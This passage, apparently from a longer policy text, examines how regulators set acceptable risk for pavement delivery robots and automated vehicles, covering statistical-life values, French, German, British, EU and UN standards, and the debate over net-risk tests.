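To make that comparison in money, analysts need a figure like the £1,336,800 in HSE's example. In the United States this figure is called the value of a statistical life, and it measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death.

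The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, an increase that reflects growth in prices and real incomes. The department began with $2.5 million in 1993, according to its memorandum *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008).

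The American figure is based largely on studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. These studies assume that workers know the danger and could have taken a safer job, which is doubtful for many of them. The figure also applies only to small risks, since hardly anybody would accept certain death for $14.2 million. Poor people can pay less for safety, so if analysts used a separate figure for each group, they would value poor people's lives less. The department avoids this by using one value for everyone.

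Whether to value children's lives more than adults' is also controversial. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's statistical life at twice an adult's. It withdrew the rule in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Under the old rule, slowing robots outside a primary school would have been worth twice as much as slowing them outside an office.

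Every safety budget implies a price on life, though some people find any such price offensive. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues that common monetary values make decisions more consistent. Without them, one ministry may refuse a cheap measure while another spends ten times as much to prevent a single death.

Suppose the second sensor would prevent one death every ten years across Starship's 2,700 robots. The benefit is $1.42 million a year, or about $526 per robot. If the sensor costs $1,000 per robot each year, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It would be required under the gross disproportion test, because even the lowest factor of two raises the cost limit to $1,052.

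### Comparing a new machine with existing risks

French law sets tolerable risk by comparison rather than by a price or a fixed number. A new transport system must be "globalement au moins équivalent", meaning at least as safe overall as what exists already. The *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from STRMTG, the French technical service for ropeways and guided transport, explains the rule for automated road vehicles that carry people or goods on predefined routes or in predefined areas. The rule protects users, staff and everybody else nearby. A company compares its system with the existing level of safety or with systems that do a comparable job, in the traffic it can reasonably expect where the system will run.

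The limit comes from the accident record of the older system, on the assumption that people have accepted that risk. It also tightens over time, because each safer system can become the standard for its successor. But if the older system was dangerous, the new one is allowed to be nearly as dangerous. The word "overall" also allows trade-offs, so an automated shuttle that brakes harder and throws more passengers to the floor could still pass if it hit fewer pedestrians.

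The right comparison for a pavement robot is unclear, because it might replace a van, a bicycle courier or the customer's own walk to the restaurant. A van endangers pedestrians far more than a person on foot does, so a company that chose the van as its comparison would get a much more generous risk limit.

If no comparable system exists, French law allows a specific safety study instead. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) describes how developers then examine each hazard separately. They may borrow a technical standard from another field or analyse the risk directly, with or without a numerical target. Developers of the most novel machines may therefore need the kind of explicit target that comparison with an existing system was meant to replace.

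The German rule of minimum endogenous mortality compares a machine with the risk of death that people already face. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, which in wealthy countries is children between about 5 and 15. EN 50126, the European railway safety standard, puts their rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system must not add significantly to it. The usual interpretation is that a person encounters about 20 such systems, so each may use a twentieth of the rate:

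2/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1/100,000 a year.

This limit is ten times stricter than the British upper limit for the public and ten times more lenient than the broadly acceptable level. Basing it on children makes sense, because HSE's average of 1 in 100 includes the very old and makes an added risk look smaller than it is for a ten-year-old. The division by 20 is harder to defend. It gives a lift and a delivery robot the same allowance, however useful each is, and people who live among 40 systems could face twice the intended total. Child mortality in Germany is also now well below 2 in 10,000, so an updated rule would be stricter.

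### Why fifty deaths at once count for more

The limits described so far concern individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. Societal risk concerns how many people an activity may kill, especially in a single accident. Two activities can have the same individual risk and differ greatly in societal risk.

Suppose two factories each have 1,000 neighbours. The first kills one neighbour every 20 years on average. The second has never hurt anyone, but about once in 1,000 years it will explode and kill 50. Both cause an average of 0.05 deaths a year, and each neighbour of either factory has a 1 in 20,000 risk of being killed each year, which is in the tolerable region.

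HSE would nevertheless reject the second factory. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The second factory's risk is five times this limit.

The number comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where many people lived near large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided it was just tolerable after improvements. HSE used that decision as a benchmark for other sites. It warns that the benchmark may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

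There are several reasons to be stricter about large accidents. An explosion that kills 50 neighbours can destroy whole families and overwhelm the local hospital. It also damages trust in the regulator. A strict limit also leaves a margin for error, which matters because nobody can watch a factory for 1,000 years and estimates of very rare events are therefore uncertain. But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. If a city spends its safety budget on preventing one spectacular accident when the same money would prevent more deaths at ordinary crossings, more people will die. Trust and uncertainty justify some extra caution, but probably not unlimited caution.

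Public concern depends on more than the number of deaths. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people in Britain each year, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm action, because some landlords were saving money on simple safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing commercial adventure activities, although few people had died doing them before.

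A delivery robot is unlikely to kill 50 people in one collision. But thousands of robots may run the same software, and a faulty update could cause many separate accidents on the same day. HSE's criterion for a single event at a single site would not cover these accidents. It would make sense to count them as one, because they would share a cause and would damage public trust much as a single large accident would.

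### Reading a limit off the public

Ministers judged on the public's behalf whether the risks at Canvey Island were tolerable. Researchers have tried to find out more directly which risks people accept, either from what they do (revealed preferences) or from what they say (expressed preferences).

The engineer Chauncey Starr took the first approach in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). For activities such as flying, skiing and using electricity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits measured in money. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

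Starr assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. But people who live with a risk, such as a chemical plant near their home, have not necessarily accepted it. They may never have heard of the risk, or they may not be able to afford to avoid it.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues therefore asked people directly, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). In Eugene, Oregon, 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies. For each one, they said whether the present risk was acceptable, whether it could be higher, or how many times safer the activity would have to be. The participants wanted most of the activities to be safer, and the risks they perceived had little to do with the benefits. This counts against Starr's assumption that society has already balanced the two. But Starr was partly right, because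 the participants would accept more risk where they saw more benefit, and more still where the risk was voluntary or familiar. The group was small and hardly typical of the American public.

The claim that self-driving cars must cut road deaths by about 75 percent also comes from expressed preferences. Liu, Yang and Xu (2018) surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin in China, and the Society for Risk Analysis publicised the results under the title *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent*. Half the respondents judged risks from human drivers and half judged risks from self-driving vehicles, with each risk given as one death per a certain number of kilometres driven or of people. Respondents could say that they would never accept the risk, would find it hard or easy to accept, or would fully accept it.

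The researchers concluded that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths.

Another of their results makes the 75 percent figure look much less reliable. Half of the respondents accepted self-driving vehicles only at a risk 350 times lower than the current global risk of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people a year. That would be a cut of 99.7 percent, to about 1 in 2 million, which is stricter than HSE's broadly acceptable level. If the factor of four to five compares the two groups' answers, the respondents who judged human drivers must also have wanted roads far safer than today's. In that case, the 75 percent figure comes from applying a ratio between two hypothetical risks to the actual number of road deaths.

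Most of the respondents presumably travel by road, at a risk that many of them would reject in a survey. It is hard to say whether their answers or their travel habits show what risk they accept. The survey is good evidence that people demand more of a machine than of a human driver, but weak evidence for any particular number. Liu and colleagues use both results in a version of HSE's regions. Vehicles less safe than human drivers would be unacceptable, those four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and those a hundred times as safe would be broadly acceptable.

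### A limit per robot-hour

Engineers who design a delivery robot need to know how often it may cause a fatal accident per hour of operation. They can derive this rate from a yearly limit, for example that delivery robots may add at most one in a million to a pedestrian's yearly risk of death. The remaining figures are invented, except for the size of Starship's fleet.

1. The pedestrian spends five hours a year close enough to a robot for it to hurt her, or about 50 seconds a day. The permitted risk for each of those hours is 1/1,000,000 ÷ 5 = 1/5,000,000.
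2. On average, a working robot has half a person within reach, for instance one person for half of the time. The permitted rate is therefore 1/5,000,000 × 1/2 = 1/10,000,000, or one fatal accident in 10 million robot-hours.
3. Each of the 2,700 robots works ten hours a day, which comes to about 10 million robot-hours a year. The fleet may then kill about one person a year.

The rate in the second step happens to equal the indicative fatality rate in the EU's rules for automated vehicles. The calculation assumes that each fatal accident kills one person and that everyone within the robot's reach is equally likely to be the victim. Children and blind pedestrians are probably at greater risk than the calculation implies, and the passengers hurt in Tallinn were outside the robot's reach.

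The result also depends heavily on how much time the pedestrian spends near robots, as the table shows.

| Person | Hours near robots per year | Permitted rate of fatal accidents | Deaths per year across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor to the city | 0.5 | 1 in 1 million robot-hours | 10 |
| Resident | 5 | 1 in 10 million robot-hours | 1 |
| Student on a campus with many robots | 50 | 1 in 100 million robot-hours | 0.1 |
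| Kiosk owner beside a loading point | 500 | 1 in 1 billion robot-hours | 0.01 |

If the limit is to protect everyone, the company has to design for the kiosk owner, which makes the requirement 100 times stricter than it would be for the resident. The company could try to make the robots 100 times safer, but moving the loading point would be far cheaper.

A regulator who looked only at individual risk would permit more deaths on busy pavements, so a fleet also needs a limit on total deaths. If a robot has five people within reach on average instead of half a person, and the resident still spends five hours a year near robots, the permitted rate rises tenfold and the fleet would be allowed to kill ten people a year. Each person's risk is unchanged because more people share the total.

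The choice of yearly limit matters just as much. Applied to each resident, the German limit of 1 in 100,000 would permit ten deaths a year across the city, and HSE's upper limit for the public would permit 100. All road traffic in Great Britain killed 409 pedestrians in 2024, according to Road Safety GB's *Data shows slight fall in road deaths in 2024*. No city would keep 2,700 delivery robots that killed 100 people a year, even if each resident's risk were just within the tolerable region.

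### Who should judge

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains no such number. Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give users the necessary information and training. Article 9(5) does not define "acceptable" or specify who makes the judgement.

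Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law.

The provider has to manage the risk, so it also makes the first judgment about whether the risk is acceptable, although an independent body or a public authority may check that judgment for some products. The provider knows the machine best but also profits from selling it, so it could measure the risk first and then call the result acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the choice of acceptance criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. The paper covers general-purpose AI, but setting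 the limit early would also prevent robot providers from adjusting it to fit their results.

Some fields specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, the authority that buys a weapon system is responsible for accepting the risk that remains. Braun and colleagues point out that the people who decide about such systems may not be the people who bear the risk. Similarly, a robot company may accept risks that fall on the pedestrians around its robots.

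Engineers can estimate how many people a fleet will kill, but their training does not qualify them to decide how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for faster lunch deliveries. HSE recognises that society, through its democratic institutions, may reject a danger that experts consider well controlled. Surveys are not a good substitute for those institutions, because the answers in Tianjin were far from the risks people take every day. An elected body has better standing to set the limit, provided it hears from the people most exposed, such as the kiosk owner. Chicago's City Council will face such a decision when its pilot programme ends.

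## The human driver as the standard

Regulators have mostly required driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as a human driver, rather than naming an acceptable number of deaths. How strict this rule is depends on which human drivers the vehicle has to match, since they include driving instructors, newly licensed teenagers and drunk drivers.

### Which human?

Before their joint report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on reforming the law, considered three possible safety standards for automated vehicles. A vehicle could be safer overall than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation paper, reports that everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to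 be safer than human drivers in general but that they disagreed beyond that. The Scottish Law Commission records the view that all three standards were too low. Families for Safe Streets, an American group that campaigns for crash victims and their relatives, proposes that driverless vehicles should have to be ten times safer than human drivers.

These standards can differ widely. Suppose that drivers are, on average, involved in six fatal collisions per billion kilometres and at fault in four of them. Suppose also that drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cover a tenth of the distance but cause half of those four. The other drivers then cause two fatal collisions in 0.9 billion kilometres, or about 2.2 per billion.

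| Standard | Own fault | Somebody else's fault | Total per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Careful and competent driver | 2.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Driver who causes no fault accident | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times safer than the average driver | not specified | not specified | 0.6 |

The average driver is the easiest of these to measure, because official statistics cover everybody. But a minority of bad drivers raises the average risk, and in this example nine-tenths of all driving is safer than average. A woman who never drives drunk or looks at her phone at the wheel would increase her risk by switching to a self-driving car that was only as safe as the average driver.

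Never causing an at-fault accident is a weaker standard than it sounds, because fault concerns blame, and a car can be blameless in a collision that a better driver would have avoided. For example, if a child runs into the road after a ball, a car that hits the child may not be at fault, even though an attentive driver would have seen the ball and braked.

In this example, a machine that drove faultlessly would still fail the tenfold standard, because other people's mistakes would involve it in two fatal collisions. It would also have to avoid at least 70 percent of those to get down to the limit of 0.6. Defensive driving can prevent some of them, but a car waiting at a red light can do little about a lorry that hits it from behind. If the machine must be ten times safer than the careful driver instead of the average one, the limit falls to 0.42.

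### The careful and competent driver

British criminal courts have long judged drivers against the standard of a competent and careful driver. Someone commits careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of such a driver. Courts apply this standard to one piece of driving at a time, without needing to know how often careful drivers crash.

The standard of the careful and competent driver becomes ambiguous when a regulator uses it to limit the risk from a whole fleet. Real drivers who are careful and competent sometimes overlook a cyclist, but under criminal law anyone who does so carelessly has fallen below the standard, so the law's imaginary driver never does. A fleet could therefore be required to match either the accident rate of real people who usually drive well or the conduct of an imaginary person who always does. The table uses the accident rate. The other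 reading is close to requiring a driver who is never at fault in an accident, which would roughly halve the permitted number of collisions.

The Department for Transport leans towards basing the standard on real drivers. It describes average drivers as including those who have the skills but are not always careful, along with those who are impaired, distracted or drunk. Careful and competent drivers are those who remain when these groups are excluded. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a narrower definition for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This would presumably exclude most motorists.

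### The British Act and its ten principles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

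A fleet can drive more safely than a careful human without reducing deaths, or reduce deaths without driving that safely. Automated taxis might drive more safely than any careful human but be so cheap that people took them instead of the train, and the extra traffic could then increase deaths. A fleet of mediocre automated cars could reduce deaths if it mainly carried people who would otherwise have driven home drunk from pubs.

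The Act would allow a standard higher than that of a careful and competent human driver. The government's draft statement of June 2026 proposes equivalence to such a driver as a minimum. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that one would add to the international requirements, and that it would delay vehicles that could already be preventing injuries. The first argument is weak, because the department admits that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged either. The argument about delay is better, provided that the vehicles waiting for approval are safer than the drivers they would replace.

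An earlier government had proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, with 56 percent of respondents in favour and 39 percent against. In 2025, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. According to the department's summary, these included seven developers or manufacturers, nine insurers and 11 safety and road-user groups, but no disability group. Some respondents called the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired, or thought it implied accepting the current number of road deaths. The second complaint applies better to a standard based on the average driver than to one based on the careful driver. One suggestion was that automated vehicles should be ten times safer than humans, while other respondents considered the proposed standard realistic.

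The draft contains ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
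9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

A driving instructor could teach most of these to a human pupil. Under principle 6, a vehicle should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. A fleet that saved lives overall but made unlit roads much more dangerous for night workers would probably fail this test, although the draft does not specify when an increase becomes disproportionate. Of the 59 respondents who answered the question in 2025, 85 percent supported a principle of equality and fairness.

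Principle 10 comes closest to defining the human driver used for comparison. If a developer uses data from human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. A company could not compare its cars on quiet suburban streets with human drivers in a city centre, or include drunk drivers in the human data to make its own record look better.

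The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The transport trade body ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). By early December, the government had published neither a response nor a final text. It plans to lay the statement before Parliament in 2027, and both Houses must approve it before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

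### What the public agreed to

The department also commissioned six workshops in Leicester, in Stirling and for people from Acle and nearby villages in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The 84 participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert and discussed driving scenarios. The share of those surveyed who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark rose from 38 percent before the workshops to 73 percent afterwards, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026).

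Much of this support probably depended on how the organisers explained the term. They showed participants a diagram that ranked careful and competent drivers above the average driver, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. Participants disagreed about how far above average it was. Some in Stirling took it to mean the best 5 percent of drivers, while another participant thought that half of drivers qualified. The researchers recommend criteria that would make the benchmark equal to the very best drivers. The government promises only something better than average in its draft statement, so the participants may have approved a stricter standard than the one it is proposing.

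People's opinions also depended on how they travelled. Most participants in the drivers' workshops believed that most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Many participants assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incidents in the scenarios, which suggests they were imagining a faultless driver. One driver in Leicester wanted the cars to be "exceptionally careful and competent".

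When the researchers asked the 84 people which evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 real-world results and 11 a comparison with a careful and competent driver. The comparison in the Act may therefore do little to reassure people unless someone independent carries it out.

DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that only 3.7 percent of survey respondents would use an automated vehicle slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 36.8 percent for a vehicle that was equally safe, 56.5 percent for one slightly safer, and three in four for one much safer. Like the answers in Tianjin, these concern hypothetical cars, but they suggest that a vehicle could meet the government's standard and most people would still not use it.

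### Why the draft has no number

Some respondents and workshop participants wanted a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department refused because there is too little data, the benchmark would be uncertain, and collision figures become available only after the vehicles are on the road.

Data are indeed scarce. Britain has roughly one road death for every 330 million kilometres driven, and a pilot fleet of 100 cars, each covering 80,000 kilometres a year, would need about 40 years to drive that far. Injuries and insurance claims are more common than deaths, so they would allow an earlier comparison with human drivers. The department itself cites the American crash record of Waymo, a driverless taxi company, as evidence that automated vehicles can outperform the average driver, but warns that other operators may do worse. A target can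 still be useful before anyone can show that a fleet meets it, because developers need to know what to design for.

Differences between types of road, thin local statistics and past problems with police records make benchmarks uncertain. These are good reasons for caution about a target for a single town, but they are less convincing for Britain as a whole. The department thinks the police problems are unlikely to affect national trends noticeably, and the government has set a national target of reducing deaths and serious injuries by 65 percent by 2035. Leaving a number out of the statement doesn't avoid the problem, because the transport secretary must report every year on whether automated vehicles are achieving the Act's two aims, and judging whether they have made the roads safer requires an estimate of what would have happened without them.

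The trade association techUK argues that direct comparisons with ordinary accident statistics will be largely ineffective until automated vehicles are as widely deployed as human-driven ones. If so, for many years it would be almost impossible to check whether the Act's second aim was being met. A comparison limited to similar roads and conditions would be imperfect but could start much earlier.

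The department's best argument is that collision figures come too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a car that has never driven on British roads. But this is an argument only against using a number for authorisation. Human drivers get a licence by passing a test of their behaviour and can lose it later for what they do on the road. The government could treat fleets the same way, authorising them on their behaviour and restricting or withdrawing them if their collision rate exceeded a set limit. The draft promises annual monitoring but specifies no such limit.

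The draft describes behaviour rather than setting a number, and examiners can test that behaviour in simulation, on a track and on the road. The same descriptions also help an investigator judge a single collision, and they match how the workshop participants talked about good driving. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have already adapted the framework that examiners use for human candidates.

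The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer. The weakness in this reasoning is that a test can miss rare errors. Suppose a car fails to detect one pedestrian in 100,000. In a test with 100 pedestrians, it has a 99.9 percent chance of detecting them all. But 1,000 of these cars, each passing 1,000 pedestrians a day, would fail to detect ten people every day. A human who drives well for an hour also shows common sense and a wish to avoid hurting people, which make dangerous lapses less likely elsewhere, but an examiner cannot assume the same of a machine. Respondents to the call for evidence also warned that automated vehicles may vary less than humans and so be consistently wrong in certain situations.

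### The United Nations rules

Britain's preference for equivalence draws heavily on rules that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two parallel texts. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has a similar purpose under a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

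In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but that was too early for Regulation No. 185. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it remains a draft until the end of January 2027.

Under Regulation No. 185, an automated driving system must, "as a general concept", be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) explains that the global regulation also combines this comparison with freedom from unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists some of the requirements in the January draft of the global text. The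 system's driving must not cause a collision, and the system should try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft contained no quantitative performance requirements. A ban on causing collisions is close to the standard of the driver who has no at-fault accidents, so the rules seem to contain two human standards of different strictness.

### A model of a driver or a list of behaviours

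Manufacturers can apply the "competent and careful" clause in two ways. They can build a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a competent and careful person would react, and compare the machine with it in the same situations. Or they can describe how such a person behaves and show that the machine behaves that way. The British draft takes the second approach.

A simple reference driver needs little more than a reaction time and a braking strength. One suggestion in the British call for evidence was that automated vehicles should beat 1.6 seconds, which it described as the reaction time that courts consider reasonable for humans. Suppose that a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and that the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The reference driver's stopping distance is

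13.9 × 1.6 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 22.2 + 13.8 = 36 metres.

The reference driver therefore hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. A machine that reacted in half a second would stop after about 21 metres, but one that reacted as slowly as the model would also pass, because the collision is classed as unavoidable under the model. If a regulator chose a shorter reaction time for the model, the machine would have to avoid more collisions, so the apparently technical choice of 1.6 seconds determines which pedestrians the car must be able to avoid hitting.

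The calculation also assumes a speed of 50 km/h. A careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h because parked vans were hiding the pavement, and would then have stopped within 18 metres even with the slow reaction time. A model that begins when the pedestrian appears tests the driver's competence but leaves out much of the care. Behavioural criteria can cover the earlier decision to slow down, but "adapt to the road" is much vaguer than a stopping distance, and assessors may disagree about whether 30 or 40 km/h was slow enough. A more elaborate model could include the choice of speed, but its designers would then have to decide what speed is slow enough.

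In May 2026, Britain proposed that the explanatory text for the clause should recognise both approaches (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A later proposal added that no approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may combine them. Manufacturers would have to explain how they determined the human standard and allowed for national differences, and to select and interpret any data on human drivers appropriately (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document: Competent and careful driver*). The full guidance document went to the World Forum's November 2026 session (GlobalAutoRegs).

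This compromise is sensible while nobody knows which approach predicts safety better. But it lets two manufacturers seek approval for similar cars using different hypothetical drivers that they chose themselves. The approval authority then has to notice if one of those drivers reacts slowly, which would make the standard easier to meet.

### The European figure

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable risk, as its recitals explain. Manufacturers set their own criteria for the remaining risk, using accident data, the performance of vehicles driven competently and carefully by people, and the state of the art. For these criteria, Annex II gives an indicative rate of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

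The figure is not binding, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

Because the indicative rate is per hour, it allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. In ten million hours, a city taxi averaging 20 km/h covers 200 million kilometres, while a coach averaging 80 km/h covers 800 million. The rate therefore allows the taxi four times as many deaths per kilometre as the coach, and about 1.65 times as many as all traffic in Britain causes now. The comparison with British traffic is rough, since city streets and motorways differ greatly in danger, but it suggests that the rate can be a less strict standard than the average human driver, let alone a careful one.

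Even so, the European approach partly answers the British objection to numbers. An indicative rate can guide designers before any crash data exist, and manufacturers can depart from it if they have a good reason. The British draft gives designers ten descriptions of good driving and leaves them to work out how often the car may fall short.

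## Whether fewer deaths overall is enough

A fleet could fall short of the British draft's descriptions of good driving and still kill fewer people than human drivers do. Many supporters of driverless cars think the lower number should settle the matter. Their argument is:

1. Whether a machine is acceptably safe depends only on the total of serious harm.
2. Driverless cars cause less serious harm in total than the human drivers they replace.
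3. Therefore driverless cars are acceptably safe, and delaying them costs lives.

A regulator who accepts the first premise applies a net test, which allows a machine if it reduces total harm. The test counts every death equally, regardless of who died or who was driving. Anyone who would keep a fleet that passes the test off the road has to explain what matters more than the lives it would have saved.

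In a 2017 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many more people would die if driverless cars were held back until they were nearly perfect. The report popularised the idea that regulators should allow driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, according to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

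Waiting until driverless cars are much safer than human drivers could lead to many preventable deaths, as a calculation with partly invented numbers shows. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose driverless cars could take over half of all driving now, and engineers need 15 years to make them 90 percent safer than humans. If the cars started out 10 percent safer and never improved, they would prevent 2,000 of the 20,000 yearly deaths in their half of the traffic, or 30,000 deaths over the 15 years. If they improved steadily from 10 to 90 percent safer, they would prevent an average of 10,000 deaths a year, or 150,000 in total. Companies may also learn faster with cars on the road, in which case waiting would delay the safer cars too.

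Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a legal scholar, agree that driverless cars should reduce total deaths but deny that this is enough. They also point out that a driverless fleet can have fewer deaths even if the computer driver makes the cars more dangerous. Suppose a fleet has 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. If people drove the same cars themselves, even fewer would die. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the brakes make up for harm that the computer driver adds. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than with it off. Someone who thinks fewer deaths overall is enough can accept this point, but should then compare a fleet with the best available alternative, not just with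 today's traffic.

### Risk moved onto pedestrians

A fleet of automated vehicles can reduce total deaths and still increase the danger to a particular group, such as children, road workers or people with limited mobility. Koopman and Widen quote Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though 900 fewer people die. This is an objection to the first premise, because the total doesn't depend on who the victims are.

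The best reply is that everyone belongs to many groups, and a large fleet will almost certainly increase the risk to at least one of them. If cyclists over 70 in a single town count as a group, hardly any fleet could pass a test that no group be put at greater risk. Nobody chose how traffic deaths are distributed today, either, so it is not obvious why a new machine must preserve that distribution.

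Whether a driverless fleet reduces risk can depend on which group is counted. In an invented example, a country of 60 million people has 1,500 road deaths a year, including 300 pedestrians. A driverless fleet cuts total deaths by a third, to 1,000, but doubles pedestrian deaths to 600. Ten million people never travel by car, and they account for a third of pedestrian deaths both before and after the change, so the number of them killed as pedestrians rises from 100 to 200 a year.

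| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Pedestrians | 300 | 600 |
| Everyone else | 1,200 | 400 |
| Yearly risk to a person who uses cars | 28 in a million | 16 in a million |
| Yearly risk to a person who never does | 10 in a million | 20 in a million |

The fleet passes the net test because 500 fewer people die. It would probably fail the British draft principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, because pedestrian deaths double while the total falls by a third.

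Most pedestrians, however, also use cars. Walking becomes more dangerous for them, but their total risk falls from 28 to 16 in a million. The people with a real complaint are the ten million who never travel by car. Car users get journeys in return for their risk, but these people get none, and their risk has doubled. It would be a poor defence for the developer to say that they used to be much safer than everyone else and that the two groups' risks are now closer together. They might get other benefits from the fleet, such as cheaper deliveries, but on a view like Hansson's the developer would have to show that the exchange was fair.

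The developer can often reduce the danger to pedestrians. Suppose the cars slow down wherever people are on foot, which brings pedestrian deaths back to 300. Some passengers find the slower cars tedious and go back to driving themselves, so other deaths rise from 400 to 500. The total is then 800, and the slower fleet is better under both tests. But if other deaths rise to 800, the total is 1,100. The slower fleet is then still better under the British principle but worse under the net test, because 100 more people die each year than with the faster fleet. A government could reasonably accept those extra deaths to avoid doubling the danger to people who never use the cars. If the only alternative to the faster fleet were today's traffic, rejecting the faster fleet would mean 500 more deaths a year, which is much harder to defend.

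Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, rejects this kind of weighing. He wants a fleet to meet every one of a series of thresholds, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. One threshold forbids any substantive increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users. Thresholds stop a company from justifying pedestrian deaths by the number of passengers it saves. But a strict threshold would exclude the fleet even if it saved 10,000 people instead of 500, which looks as one-sided as counting only total deaths.

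### Negligence and blame

Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They describe a driverless car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing. A human who did this would normally be negligent, and a court would not acquit him on the grounds that he had driven perfectly for 40 years.

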